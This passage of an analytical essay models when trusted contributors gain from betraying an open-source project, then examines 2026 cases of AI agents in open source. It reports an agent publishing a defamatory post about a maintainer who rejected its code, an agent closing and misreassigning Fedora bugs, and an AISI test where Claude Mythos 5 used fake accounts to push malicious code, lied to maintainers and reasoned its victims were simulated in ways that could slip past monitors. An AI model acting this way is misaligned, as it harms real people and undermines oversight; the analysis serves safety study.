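An identifier that can't be replaced makes a second betrayal much harder, but it may not prevent the first. In Friedman and Resnick's game, the gain from cheating is always 1, however good the player's record, so dues of a fixed size are enough to deter it. The players also don't know when they will leave. Friedman and Resnick acknowledge that people who choose when to leave may cheat just before they go, and a patient attacker can plan to do this.

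### The gain from betrayal in a single period

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation brings it more business and therefore more to steal, so it doesn't assume that every betrayal is worth the same. The paper focuses on AI agents that trade on blockchains, where creating a new identity can be cheap, but the model applies to anyone in that position.

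The table lists its main quantities, with invented values for a worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F | reputation level, from 0 to 1: how well others rate the agent | |
| M | depth of record, from 0 to 1: how much evidence supports the rating | |
| v(F,M) | entrusted volume: the value passing through the agent's hands in one period | 10 |
| θ | extractable share: how much of that volume a betrayer can take | 0.8 |
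| f | honest fee per unit of volume | 0.1 |
| κR | cost of restarting after a betrayal | 5 |
| κS | stake per unit of volume, which a betrayer forfeits | 0 or 0.3 |
| a | cost, per period, of tying up one unit of stake | 0.05 |

Both F and M increase the entrusted volume, v, and each matters more when the other is high. In their numerical work, Gatta and colleagues set v to √(FM). A perfect rating with a depth of 0.01 then attracts a tenth of the business it would attract with a full record.

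In each period the agent either works honestly or betrays its customers. An agent that betrays them takes θv, loses its stake and pays to restart:

(θ − κS)v − κR

An honest agent earns its fee, less the cost of tying up the stake and the cost c(q) of doing work of quality q:

fv − aκSv − c(q)

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the one-period gain from betrayal:

[θ − f − κS(1 − a)]v − κR + c(q)

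The factor (1 − a) appears because only an honest agent bears the cost of keeping a stake tied up, which offsets a little of what a betrayer forfeits. Since c(q) is never negative, betrayal must bring in more than honesty in this period whenever

[θ − f − κS(1 − a)]v − κR > 0

Without a stake, the left-hand side in the example is 0.7 × 10 − 5 = 2, so betrayal pays more. With a stake of 0.3, it is 0.415 × 10 − 5 = −0.85. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a negative result doesn't prove that honesty pays more. If doing the work well costs more than 0.85, the agent still earns more this period by betraying its customers.

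A better reputation can give an agent a strong reason to cheat where it had none, because others entrust it with more while the cost of restarting stays the same. Without a stake, cheating pays only when the agent is entrusted with more than 5 ÷ 0.7, or about 7.1. An agent entrusted with 5 would lose 1.5 by cheating, while one entrusted with 20 would gain 9. The stake of 0.3 raises the threshold to about 12, but an agent entrusted with 20 would still gain 3.3.

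### Adding the value of staying honest

All this leaves out the future. An agent that betrays its customers gives up the fees its reputation would have brought in, and those may be worth far more than 2. Gatta and colleagues therefore introduce a discount factor β, between 0 and 1, for how much the agent values a payoff one period later compared with the same payoff now. They write V for the most an agent can earn in total, in present value, from a given reputation onwards. The full temptation to betray is then

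Δ = [θ − f − κS(1 − a)]v − κR + βV(after betrayal) − max[βV(after honest work) − c(q)]

where the agent chooses the quality of honest work that makes the last bracket as large as possible. Betrayal pays when Δ is positive.

A better reputation increases both the amount an agent can steal and the future income it would lose, so Δ may go either way as reputation grows. Gatta and colleagues get an explicit answer when reputations change very slowly. An honest agent then earns about the same in every period, which is worth (f − aκS)v ÷ (1 − β) in total. Temptation rises with reputation if

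(θ − κS)(1 − β) > f − aκS

and falls if the inequality goes the other way. Without a stake, it rises when θ is greater than f ÷ (1 − β), that is, when the share an agent can steal once exceeds the value of all its future fees per unit of volume.

In the example, the turning point is a discount factor of 0.875. If a new identity would earn next to nothing, the totals without a stake are:

| | v = 10 | v = 20 |
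|---|---|---|
| Betray now | 3 | 11 |
| Stay honest, β = 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| Stay honest, β = 0.95 | 20 | 40 |

An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 does better by staying honest, and its reason to do so strengthens as its reputation grows. With a discount factor of 0.8, it does better by staying honest at a volume of 10, even though betrayal would gain 2 in that period, but by betraying its customers once the volume passes about 16.7. The one-period calculation put this threshold at 7.1, so it overstated the temptation to betray. But it correctly showed that a less patient agent can become more dangerous as people trust it more.

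Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model by computer, without assuming that reputations change slowly. The explicit formula was almost exact when a reputation moved a thousandth of the way to its new value each period. As they raised that fraction towards a fifth, the formula became less accurate, and temptation no longer rose with reputation at every level. The paper doesn't test these results against data from actual markets.

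An agent has more reason to betray its customers if it can keep its name and part of its reputation afterwards than if it must start again from almost nothing. In the computed cases, forcing a restart generally reduced the range of reputations at which betrayal was worthwhile. The danger here is that a cheat keeps much of its good reputation, whereas Friedman and Resnick worried about cheats who shed a bad record.

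### What a stake can and cannot change

A stake makes betrayal less profitable even for an agent that doesn't care about its future. With a discount factor of 0.8, a stake of 0.3 raises the volume at which betrayal becomes more profitable than honesty from about 16.7 to 66.7. A stake of 0.4 makes honesty more profitable at any volume.

But stakes also make honest work less profitable. If the cost *a* of tying up money is greater than 1 − β, a larger stake can make betrayal more tempting for agents with very good reputations, because it reduces their future income from honest work more than it reduces what they would gain by betrayal. Gatta and colleagues show that, in the slow-change case, this never turns an honest agent into a betrayer as long as honest work remains profitable after the cost of the stake. They leave open what happens when honest work is no longer profitable.

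They also find that agents who stay honest put less effort into their work as the required stake rises, because extra business is worth less to them. They advise setting the smallest stake that prevents betrayal.

The model assumes that a betrayer always loses the stake. If the chance of losing it were one in two, betrayal in the one-period example with a stake of 0.3 would gain 0.65 instead of losing 0.85. A stake therefore works best for misconduct that is easy to prove, such as taking payment and delivering nothing.

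The restart cost is also a weaker deterrent than it looks, because someone who doesn't intend to come back needn't pay it. Without that cost or a stake, the one-period gain in the example is 7 instead of 2. An agent with a discount factor of 0.8 would value betrayal at 8 and honesty at 5, so it would betray its customers at a volume where it stayed honest in the original calculation. With a discount factor of 0.95, honesty would still be the better choice, by 20 to 8.

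### When the prize is access or influence

In the model, the money an agent handles is a natural measure of what it could steal. The XZ Utils case had no comparable measure because Jia Tan handled no customers' funds. Release rights were valuable there because they offered a way into other people's computers.

The same pattern holds when the reward is access. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) modelled a spy who may have a secret source of information about a target. At first the spy doesn't act on the information, so as to seem ignorant. The target then acts more openly, which makes the information more valuable, until the spy acts on it and no longer seems ignorant. *Trusting a Double Agent* analyses an agent dealing with two rival intelligence organisations, and finds that the more one organisation trusts the agent, the more inclined the agent is to side against that organisation. The agent can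 gain an intelligence advantage only over an organisation that trusts it.

The numbers fit less well because Gatta and colleagues cap θ at 1. Nobody can steal more money than passes through their hands, but access to a computer may be worth far more to an attacker than anything its owner pays or entrusts to a maintainer. If θ were 3 in the example, a stake would have to be about 2.5 times the entrusted volume to remove the one-period gain. Tying up that much would cost an honest agent 0.126 per unit of volume, more than its fee of 0.1, so honest agents would leave. Gatta and colleagues left this case open, and it suggests that stakes are poorly suited to positions whose abuse mainly harms third parties.

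Open source projects also tend to grant authority in steps, so the temptation to betray trust jumps when a contributor is promoted instead of rising smoothly with reputation. The temptation may also depend on whether a project reaches one particular target. The attacker behind the compromise of the event-stream package wanted to reach users of the Copay wallet, so the package's millions of other downloads were largely irrelevant.

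Influence poses a different problem because people may never notice its misuse. A reviewer who recommends rejecting a rival's paper can present this as an honest opinion, and the editor may go on trusting them. In the model's terms, the betrayer keeps the same identity and almost all of its reputation, which makes betrayal more attractive. The reviewer can also do it again with the next paper, so a model of a single, visible theft fits such cases poorly.

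### When the controller does not want the honest income

Reputation deters betrayal in this model because honest work pays. Volunteers usually earn no fee, but they may value other benefits of their position, such as esteem. Brennan and Pettit (2004), in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet*, argue that the desire for esteem still influences people who act under pseudonyms, even though they can change names to escape a bad reputation. If so, esteem gives an honest volunteer something like a positive f. Someone who created a name only to attack a project probably gets much less from the esteem attached to that name.

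Such an attacker can be described as patient, with a high discount factor β, but with f equal to zero. This fits better than a very low β, because someone who ignores the future wouldn't spend two years writing documentation and answering questions. When f is zero, future honest income is worth nothing to the attacker, however patient they are, and temptation always rises with reputation. Patience normally keeps people honest in the model, but here it only lets the attacker wait for a larger prize.

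The best time for such a person to strike depends on how fast their authority is growing. Leaving aside the labour and the risk of exposure, the attacker gains by waiting another period only if the prize grows faster than they discount the delay, which for β = 0.95 means more than about 5 per cent per period. Jia Tan could already publish releases in 2023, so another year of good work would probably have added little. The betrayal in early 2024 is consistent with this reasoning, but the attacker may simply have needed the time to write the backdoor.

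Dues and stakes have less effect on attackers like this. Dues discourage a cheat who wants to keep coming back, but someone planning a single betrayal has to pay them only once. The threat of losing money deters people only as much as they value the money. Friedman and Resnick give the example of rich players who value a unit of money one hundredth as much as poor players do. A well-funded attacker could treat a forfeited stake as an ordinary expense, though a large stake might still deter criminals who want a profit.

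Some people may want to harm the institution itself. Friedman and Resnick allow for a small proportion of players who enjoy seeing others suffer, and their dues arrangement still works because each malicious act does limited damage. That assumption is reasonable in a game where the worst outcome is a loss of 1, but much less so for software releases, where one account can harm thousands of users at once.

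### When the build phase is useful

An attacker who builds trust through sound work also leaves useful work behind, as Jia Tan did. Gatta and colleagues show when betrayal benefits the agent, but they don't model the institution's payoffs, so their results don't show whether the institution was wrong to trust the agent.

Sound patches can be seen as unusually productive dues. Friedman and Resnick found that dues work most efficiently when newcomers' losses go to established members instead of being wasted, as they are in a slow registration process. A patch takes time to write and review, but the project gets working code. An honest newcomer might have written the patch anyway. An attacker also needs patches anyway, to build a track record, so these dues are only a modest obstacle.

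Atakan and colleagues study a similar case, in which an adviser gains from communicating even with a decision-maker who will eventually act on a bias. The adviser does not want to expose the bias at the outset, because the two could then no longer communicate usefully. An institution could likewise be better off accepting years of good work from a hidden enemy than turning them away, provided the eventual harm is small enough.

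The adviser in that model can adjust how important each decision is, which limits the loss at every stage. A small software project usually can't divide up the right to publish a release in the same way. Suppose a promoted contributor does work worth 20 to everyone who depends on the project, and a betrayal would do them 100,000 worth of harm. Promotions then do more harm than good on average once more than one in 5,000 goes to an attacker. Users would suffer most of that harm, while the maintainer who decides on the promotion gets much of the contributor's help.

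## AI agents with contributor accounts in open source

An open-source project deciding how far to trust a newcomer may now be dealing with an AI agent. Three cases from the first half of 2026 are public in enough detail to test against the three conditions given earlier: the agent makes sound contributions, gains authority or credibility from them, and deliberately does harm that depends on that authority or credibility.

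### Kai Gritun: many merges and no known betrayal

In February 2026 Nolan Lawson, who maintains the JavaScript database PouchDB, received an email from a sender named Kai Gritun, who claimed to be an autonomous AI agent with "6+ merged PRs" (pull requests) on OpenClaw. The sender offered to work on open issues in PouchDB or Lawson's other projects, starting small to prove its quality.

Lawson also works for Socket, which sells security tools to software developers. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that a background check on the sender found a GitHub account dating from 1 February. By mid-February, the account had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories (where projects keep their code), and 22 projects had accepted 23 of its commits. Its accepted and pending changes included work on Nx, a development tool, a plugin for the code checker ESLint,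 and a software kit from the internet company Cloudflare. Nothing on the GitHub profile identified the account as an AI agent, and Lawson knew only because of the email.

Socket called this "reputation farming", meaning that the account was generating activity to look trustworthy. It inferred the motive from Kai Gritun's advertised offer of paid help with setting up and maintaining OpenClaw. Socket also compared the case to XZ Utils, arguing that an agent could now build a reputation like Jia Tan's in far less time.

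The projects did receive working code, and Socket itself accepted that the activity was not malicious, that it had passed human review and that "open source got improvements". Wanting a reputation is also weak evidence of wanting to misuse it, since many human programmers contribute to well-known projects partly so that they can mention it to clients, and few people would call that an attack.

Socket argued that it hardly matters whether this agent had malicious instructions, because anyone can see the incentive to build trust quickly and turn it into influence or money. That is a fair argument about what others might do, but it means Kai Gritun illustrates the risk rather than being an instance of it. Socket also has a commercial interest in the warning, since it sells protection against such attacks. So does the API security company Wallarm, whose head of AI security, Eugene Neelou, commented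 that projects relying on informal trust will struggle. These interests are a reason to look closely at the comparison with XZ, though not to doubt the number of pull requests.

That comparison seems to overstate what the account had gained. Its 23 commits were spread over 22 projects, one each except for a single project that took two. The six or more merges at OpenClaw don't fit that total, so either the count leaves them out or the email exaggerated. Jia Tan's early patches were fewer, but they all went to one tired maintainer, who came to depend on the help. Kai Gritun's record might impress a stranger who counts merges, but it gave nobody much reason to hand over a project, and there is no report of any project granting the account merge or release rights.

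Still, the email to Lawson shows how a record in one place can help an agent get started in another. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), a study of how developers use coding agents, suggests that a contributor's reputation affects whether maintainers merge agent-written pull requests, much as it does for code that people write themselves. Some maintainers also ask for very little. A record like Kai Gritun's would probably look better than the one that satisfied event-stream's author.

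The first condition is less straightforward here than it was for Jia Tan, because some maintainers would not want even good code if they knew everything about its sender. According to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of popular projects' rules, policies that accept help from AI still largely forbid agents working alone. If any of the 22 projects had such a rule, its maintainers merged a contribution they would have refused had they known an agent working alone sent it. The deception would be small and would concern the sender rather than the quality of the code.

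That aside, Kai Gritun meets the first condition and, to a modest degree, the second. Nobody has reported anything that would meet the third.

### MJ Rathbun: pressure without a reputation

Ten days after the Kai Gritun account opened, another agent, MJ Rathbun, responded to the rejection of its code by attacking the maintainer who had rejected it. The maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, is a volunteer on matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The project requires a human who understands the change to take responsibility for any new code. MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent, had sent a pull request meant to make part of the library faster, and Shambaugh closed it as a matter of routine.

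The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) that the agent used his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, searched the internet for his personal information, and presented invented details as fact. The post blamed the rejection on insecurity and fear of competition. In a second post, the agent listed lessons from the episode, one of which was to "fight back". It later published an apology but left the original post up.

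Shambaugh closed the request because the maintainers had set the task aside for beginners, which had nothing to do with the quality of the code. Shambaugh had found the possible improvement, measured it and written it up so that a new programmer could learn from making the change. This preparation took longer than making the change would have, and it would have been wasted on an agent that might be gone next week. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh adds that the maintainers later decided the gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, so they wouldn't have merged the change from anyone.

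The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the project as a social experiment, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The aim was to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing.

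The Shamblog reproduces a statement in which the operator describes telling the agent to find and fix bugs in science-related projects, open pull requests, answer comments and blog often about its work. After that, the operator mostly sent replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. After hearing of the angry reaction, the operator told the agent only that it should act more professionally. The operator didn't explain in the statement why the agent kept running for six more days.

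The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. It contained no instruction to attack anyone. OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves, and the operator did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared.

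Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human was only pretending to be an agent. The evidence for the first explanation is that the posts came too quickly for a person to have done the research by hand, the writing looked machine-made, and the pull request, attack and apology all fell within one unbroken 59-hour stretch of activity. But nobody can check an anonymous statement, and the operator could have sent instructions at any time during those hours. The speed and style of the posts are good evidence that a machine wrote the text, but much weaker evidence about who had the idea, because a one-line instruction would have produced the same speed and style.

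Whoever had the idea, the case doesn't meet the definition. The agent had been active on GitHub before, but this was its first pull request to matplotlib and the maintainers refused it, so it had no standing there to betray. It didn't need standing to put pressure on a maintainer, since anyone can publish an insulting blog post. The nearest parallel in the XZ case is the accounts that complained to Lasse Collin, but if those were sockpuppets, they were promoting another contributor, who stayed polite. MJ Rathbun complained on its own behalf, under its own name, and got nothing merged.

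The attack had some effect on Shambaugh's reputation. His rough impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally from people who had followed a link to the agent's post and had not read his account or the original discussion. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, which the site later admitted.

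The two sides also risked very different things. Shambaugh writes under his own name and expects future employers to search for it. The operator was anonymous, and the agent's name was a pseudonym that could easily be replaced. Shambaugh argues that institutions depend on reputation being hard to build and hard to destroy. Kai Gritun's case is some evidence that it isn't hard to build, at least where people judge by the number of merges, and MJ Rathbun's is some evidence that it isn't hard to destroy.

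### Fedora: an agent in an established account

The Fedora case involved an account that already had a history of activity. On 27 May 2026 Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for the Linux distribution Fedora, wrote to the account's owner on a public project mailing list. He said the contributor seemed to be using an AI agent to deal with Fedora's bugs and that the results were "kind of erratic".

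The agent had assigned dozens of bug reports to the contributor's account, although the contributor didn't maintain the affected software and so couldn't fix it in Fedora. It had closed some reports as soon as it sent a proposed fix to the software's original developers, before any fix had reached Fedora's users. It had closed others as not being bugs, sometimes with a comment that only restated the report. In one, it blamed the computer's firmware with complete confidence and recommended installing a driver, which Williamson thought would be difficult and possibly harmful to install.

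The most serious episode involved Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora on a computer. The agent sent a pull request that supposedly fixed a fault causing installations to fail. LWN, a Linux news site, explains in *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) that the patch instead made the installer keep a kernel setting that seemed unrelated to the fault. When the maintainer objected, the agent replied with one justification after another. These "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer", in Williamson's words, and the change was merged. Another developer, Eric Sandeen, looked briefly at the kernel's code and found no basis for the claim that the setting prevented a crash.

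Martin Kolman of the Anaconda team confirmed on 28 May that the team had reverted the change. He then found that Anaconda 45.5, released two days earlier, included two of the agent's pull requests, and suggested withdrawing that build as a precaution. Version 45.6 reverted both pull requests. Kevin Fenzi, another Fedora contributor, removed the account from its groups so that it could no longer reassign or close bugs.

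Meanwhile the contributor had told Williamson that someone had compromised his credentials and that he had not been running the agent. He wrote to the list that he was back in control and gave the name of his real GitHub account. Williamson replied that this account was an hour old, and that the recent messages didn't read like the contributor's earlier ones and might themselves be the work of an AI model. Williamson saw three possibilities:

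- the contributor was telling the truth and had recovered his accounts;
- there had been no break-in and he had run the agent all along;
- an attacker still controlled his email and was writing the replies.

Williamson did not claim to know which was right, and nobody has settled it publicly since.

According to LWN, the account's activity in Fedora's bug tracker went back to at least 2016, and the contributor had joined discussions since at least 2018, though he was never especially active. Williamson reviewed the account's activity for the year and found nothing suspicious in January. The first odd changes dated from 7 April, when the account changed a bug's urgency without giving a reason, and they became regular from 12 May.

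If either version of the break-in is true, the agent, or whoever ran it, borrowed a reputation that the contributor had earned years earlier, without first building its own. That reputation explains only part of what happened. It gave the agent permission to reassign and close bugs, but the Anaconda pull request came from a separate GitHub account, and Kolman recalled that its sender had first looked like "a new eager contributor". The agent therefore seems to have got its worst change merged by persistence. The maintainers spent a good deal of time on its pull requests and found its answers a bit weird but still plausible.

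If the contributor ran the agent himself, the reputation was his own and he merely used a bad tool with his account. The first two conditions might then hold for the bug tracker. The third would still fail unless he meant to do harm, and carelessness would explain the record at least as well as malice.

The motive is equally unclear. Williamson said that nothing he had found looked outright malicious. Kolman agreed, but pointed out that preparation for an attack could look very similar, as it had with XZ, and that an automated version might resemble what Fedora had just seen. Some of the agent's targets, including the installer, would interest an attacker. A second GitHub account that Williamson linked to the same agent had sent a change to lxqt-policykit, which helps a desktop's administration tools get extra privileges, and one to a command-line tool for openSUSE, another distribution.

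On the other hand, an agent told to fix bugs all over Linux would eventually come across sensitive software. A patient attacker would also have wanted to avoid attention, and publicly reassigning dozens of bugs attracts it. The agent's work would have been a poor way to build trust, because its best-known patch was wrong and wasted the maintainers' time, while Jia Tan's early patches were correct. The evidence fits a badly supervised experiment better than a planned attack, although an incompetent attacker could have left similar evidence.

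The affair also reopened an argument about how easily someone could take over a more powerful account. On Fedora's developer mailing list, Daniel Berrangé complained that the XZ attack had led only to advice that the most privileged packagers should use two-factor authentication. Michael Catanzaro, who had not turned it on for Fedora because it worked so badly with other software, conceded that an intruder in a packager's account could "push malware more or less directly to users". Fabio Valentini noted that the agent had worked through the bug tracker, which uses separate accounts, so a stricter Fedora login might not have prevented this incident.

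An attacker who takes over a trusted account doesn't have to build trust first. Chiang (2026) observes in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that the malicious releases in both the XZ attack and the later Shai-Hulud worm came from developer accounts that people already trusted. Holding the human responsible doesn't help much in such cases. It's FOSS notes in *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* that Fedora's policy already made contributors accountable for what they submit with AI. In that incident, however, nobody could establish which human was in control.

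### Attacks with no build phase

Other agents in 2026 did clear harm, or tried to, without first earning anyone's trust. From late February, an agent called hackerbot-claw sent malicious contributions to several projects. The contributions were themselves the attack, as the flawed patches from the University of Minnesota had been. One target was the software company Datadog, whose engineers Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper described the episode in *When an AI agent came knocking*. Datadog, like Socket, sells security products.

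On 11 May, hundreds of malicious packages appeared on RubyGems, the public registry for Ruby software. RubyGems responded that month by suspending new registrations, which suggests that the packages came from new accounts rather than established ones. In September, a group of AI researchers attributed the packages to agents that OpenAI was testing internally, according to The News International's *OpenAI agents uploaded ‘hundreds of malicious packages’ during testing* (2026). *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI was investigating. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a model combined malicious code with fake accounts that pressured a real maintainer.

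Agents have therefore carried out most parts of the strategy, but separately. Kai Gritun produced sound work and used it to seek more, and MJ Rathbun pressured a maintainer. The Fedora agent acted with someone else's standing, and the agents behind the later attacks submitted malicious code. No publicly reported case up to early December 2026 appears to combine all three conditions.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the three main cases came to light through the agents' own conduct. Kai Gritun said in an email that it was an agent, MJ Rathbun blogged about its grievances, and the agent in Fedora made dozens of visible mistakes. An agent that did good work from an ordinary-looking account would have given maintainers little reason to investigate.

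Such agents are also hard to find by searching. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, notes that many coding agents change code under a developer's own identity and leave no distinguishing mark. A search limited to accounts labelled as bots would therefore miss nearly all the work that agents do. In *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (2026), a combination of detection methods found 850,157 commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while looking up known bot accounts found only 28,154 of them, or 3.3 per cent. Most of the rest presumably come from developers using the tool in the ordinary way, so the figures don't point to a hidden population of attackers.

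It is also early to look for a betrayal by an agent. Jia Tan published the backdoor almost 28 months after sending a first patch. An agent that started contributing when OpenClaw appeared in November 2025 and kept the same pace would not publish a backdoor until March 2028.

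## Whether AI models deceive maintainers without being told to

Outsiders have never seen the full instructions given to the agents that wrote to Nolan Lawson, attacked Scott Shambaugh and disrupted Fedora, so those cases are poor evidence of what an AI model will do on its own initiative. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced AI models, is better evidence. AISI staff wrote the instructions, and investigators could later read what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote down beforehand.

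### An exercise that reached real people

AISI regularly tests AI agents by having them try to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. In July 2026 it ran seven models a total of 122 times on a new network and an existing one to compare the two networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. They then found that agents in 10 of the runs had taken a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations on the live internet.

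Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the 19 belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so they were not all separate incidents.

The conditions made such behaviour more likely than in ordinary use. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous activity. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, the instructions also mistakenly put the intended route off limits, so an agent that obeyed them had little chance of succeeding. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious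 Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route anyway in 7 of 10 such runs. AISI also saw unsanctioned behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly, so the mistake does not explain all of the behaviour.

### Pressure on a maintainer

The most serious episode took place in one of the runs with faulty instructions. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's findings, reports that Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then found that a machine in the exercise contacted GitHub, and concluded that the machine might download malicious code if the agent could add some to a project there. It chose a project whose owners had nothing to do with the test.

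Mythos 5 sent a malicious pull request and emailed the maintainers while posing as a human user. An outside developer ran some of the agent's other code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. The agent then created a second account and used it to vouch for the change by email and endorse it in the public discussion. When a reviewer pointed out problems, XenoSpectrum reports, the agent called them an "honest mistake" and pretended to fix them while trying to add the malicious code again. The maintainers never approved the change. The agent was still pressing them when the run ended because it had reached its limit on how much text it could process.

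AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but warned that in several cases people's vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, had narrowly prevented it. Anthropic called the agent's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It had not seen a model manipulate real people this way in any earlier incident or internal test.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. But the task was to break into a network, which human hackers often do by deceiving people. The result is therefore better evidence of how far a model will go with a hostile assignment than of whether it would set itself one.

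The second account resembles the accounts that pressed Lasse Collin to share control of XZ Utils. But unlike Jia Tan, Mythos 5 had not sent the maintainers any useful patches, and a careful maintainer would give little weight to one unknown account's praise for another.

Some of the agents' other actions would be more useful for a long deception. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 tried in one run to log in to a real developer's GitHub account, which would have let it use that developer's reputation. AISI also found that one agent had left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its old accounts. Later agents found these accounts and used them. The accounts had no good record to inherit, but a series of agents could maintain one by sharing an account in this way, even if each agent ran for only a few days.

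### What Mythos 5 did and what it said when asked

Mythos 5 referred to the maintainers as "personas" during the episode. If it mistook them for characters in the exercise, its lies are weaker evidence that it is willing to deceive real people. Working for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the episode with different information.

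A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so an agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change and replaced misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones. They then applied up to 16 further edits stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the agent was on the real internet.

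They used these summaries in two sets of trials. In one, the model resumed its task for up to 50 turns, while another AI model simulated the responses of websites and tools so that nothing reached the real internet. In the other, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

After about four edits, on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But this made no difference to what it did when it resumed the task. With all 16 edits in place, it continued the attack in every one of 25 samples. (The researchers counted preparing a harmful action as continuing, as well as attempting or completing one.)

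Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The prohibition appears to have worked much better than evidence that someone would be hurt, although with so few samples the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 31 per cent. They note that an operator would usually put such a rule in the agent's instructions rather than in its summary. A model might follow it more reliably there.

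Six of the seven models compared, including Mythos 5, often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm a real person. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. The gap between the models' answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

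Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds that they considered clearly invalid. The most common, found in 90 per cent of responses, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Another, found in 49 per cent, was that the maintainer invited feedback or contributions. Both are ordinary features of open-source projects run by people. Mythos 5 also cited the system clock showing 2026, which was the correct year.

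The researchers think Mythos 5 was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion would let it finish the task acceptably. All the invalid reasons they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. This alone is not conclusive, because a model arguing for the truth can use valid reasons and may not need invalid ones. But Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated the longer it worked on the task, although the evidence had not changed. The researchers suspect that its training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they lacked the information needed to check this.

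Bad reasoning of this kind could make a dishonest agent harder to catch. Developers often use automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and a monitor may accept a harmful action if the model describes the victim as part of an exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier incident that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed for this reason. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic believes the safeguards on Fable 5, its generally available model, would have flagged the behaviour in the AISI incident immediately if they had been switched on.

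### The test with 100 scenarios

Since the replays all started from one unusual episode, AISI also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see how common the behaviour was. Each began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge. The researchers recorded how far the model went towards attacking an outside party, such as an open-source maintainer. The stages ranged from investigating a target, through creating a fake identity and influencing a human reviewer, to trying to deliver malicious code. The table gives the results for that last stage from Järviniemi and colleagues' paper, along with the main reason models gave for stopping before it.

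| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | out of bounds or harmful |
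| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The last two rows have the same rate for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would not work. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might find a way around the obstacles. Consistent with this, the rate rose from 0 to 7 to 32 per cent over three successive OpenAI models, although the two later ones more often gave scope or harm as their reason for stopping.

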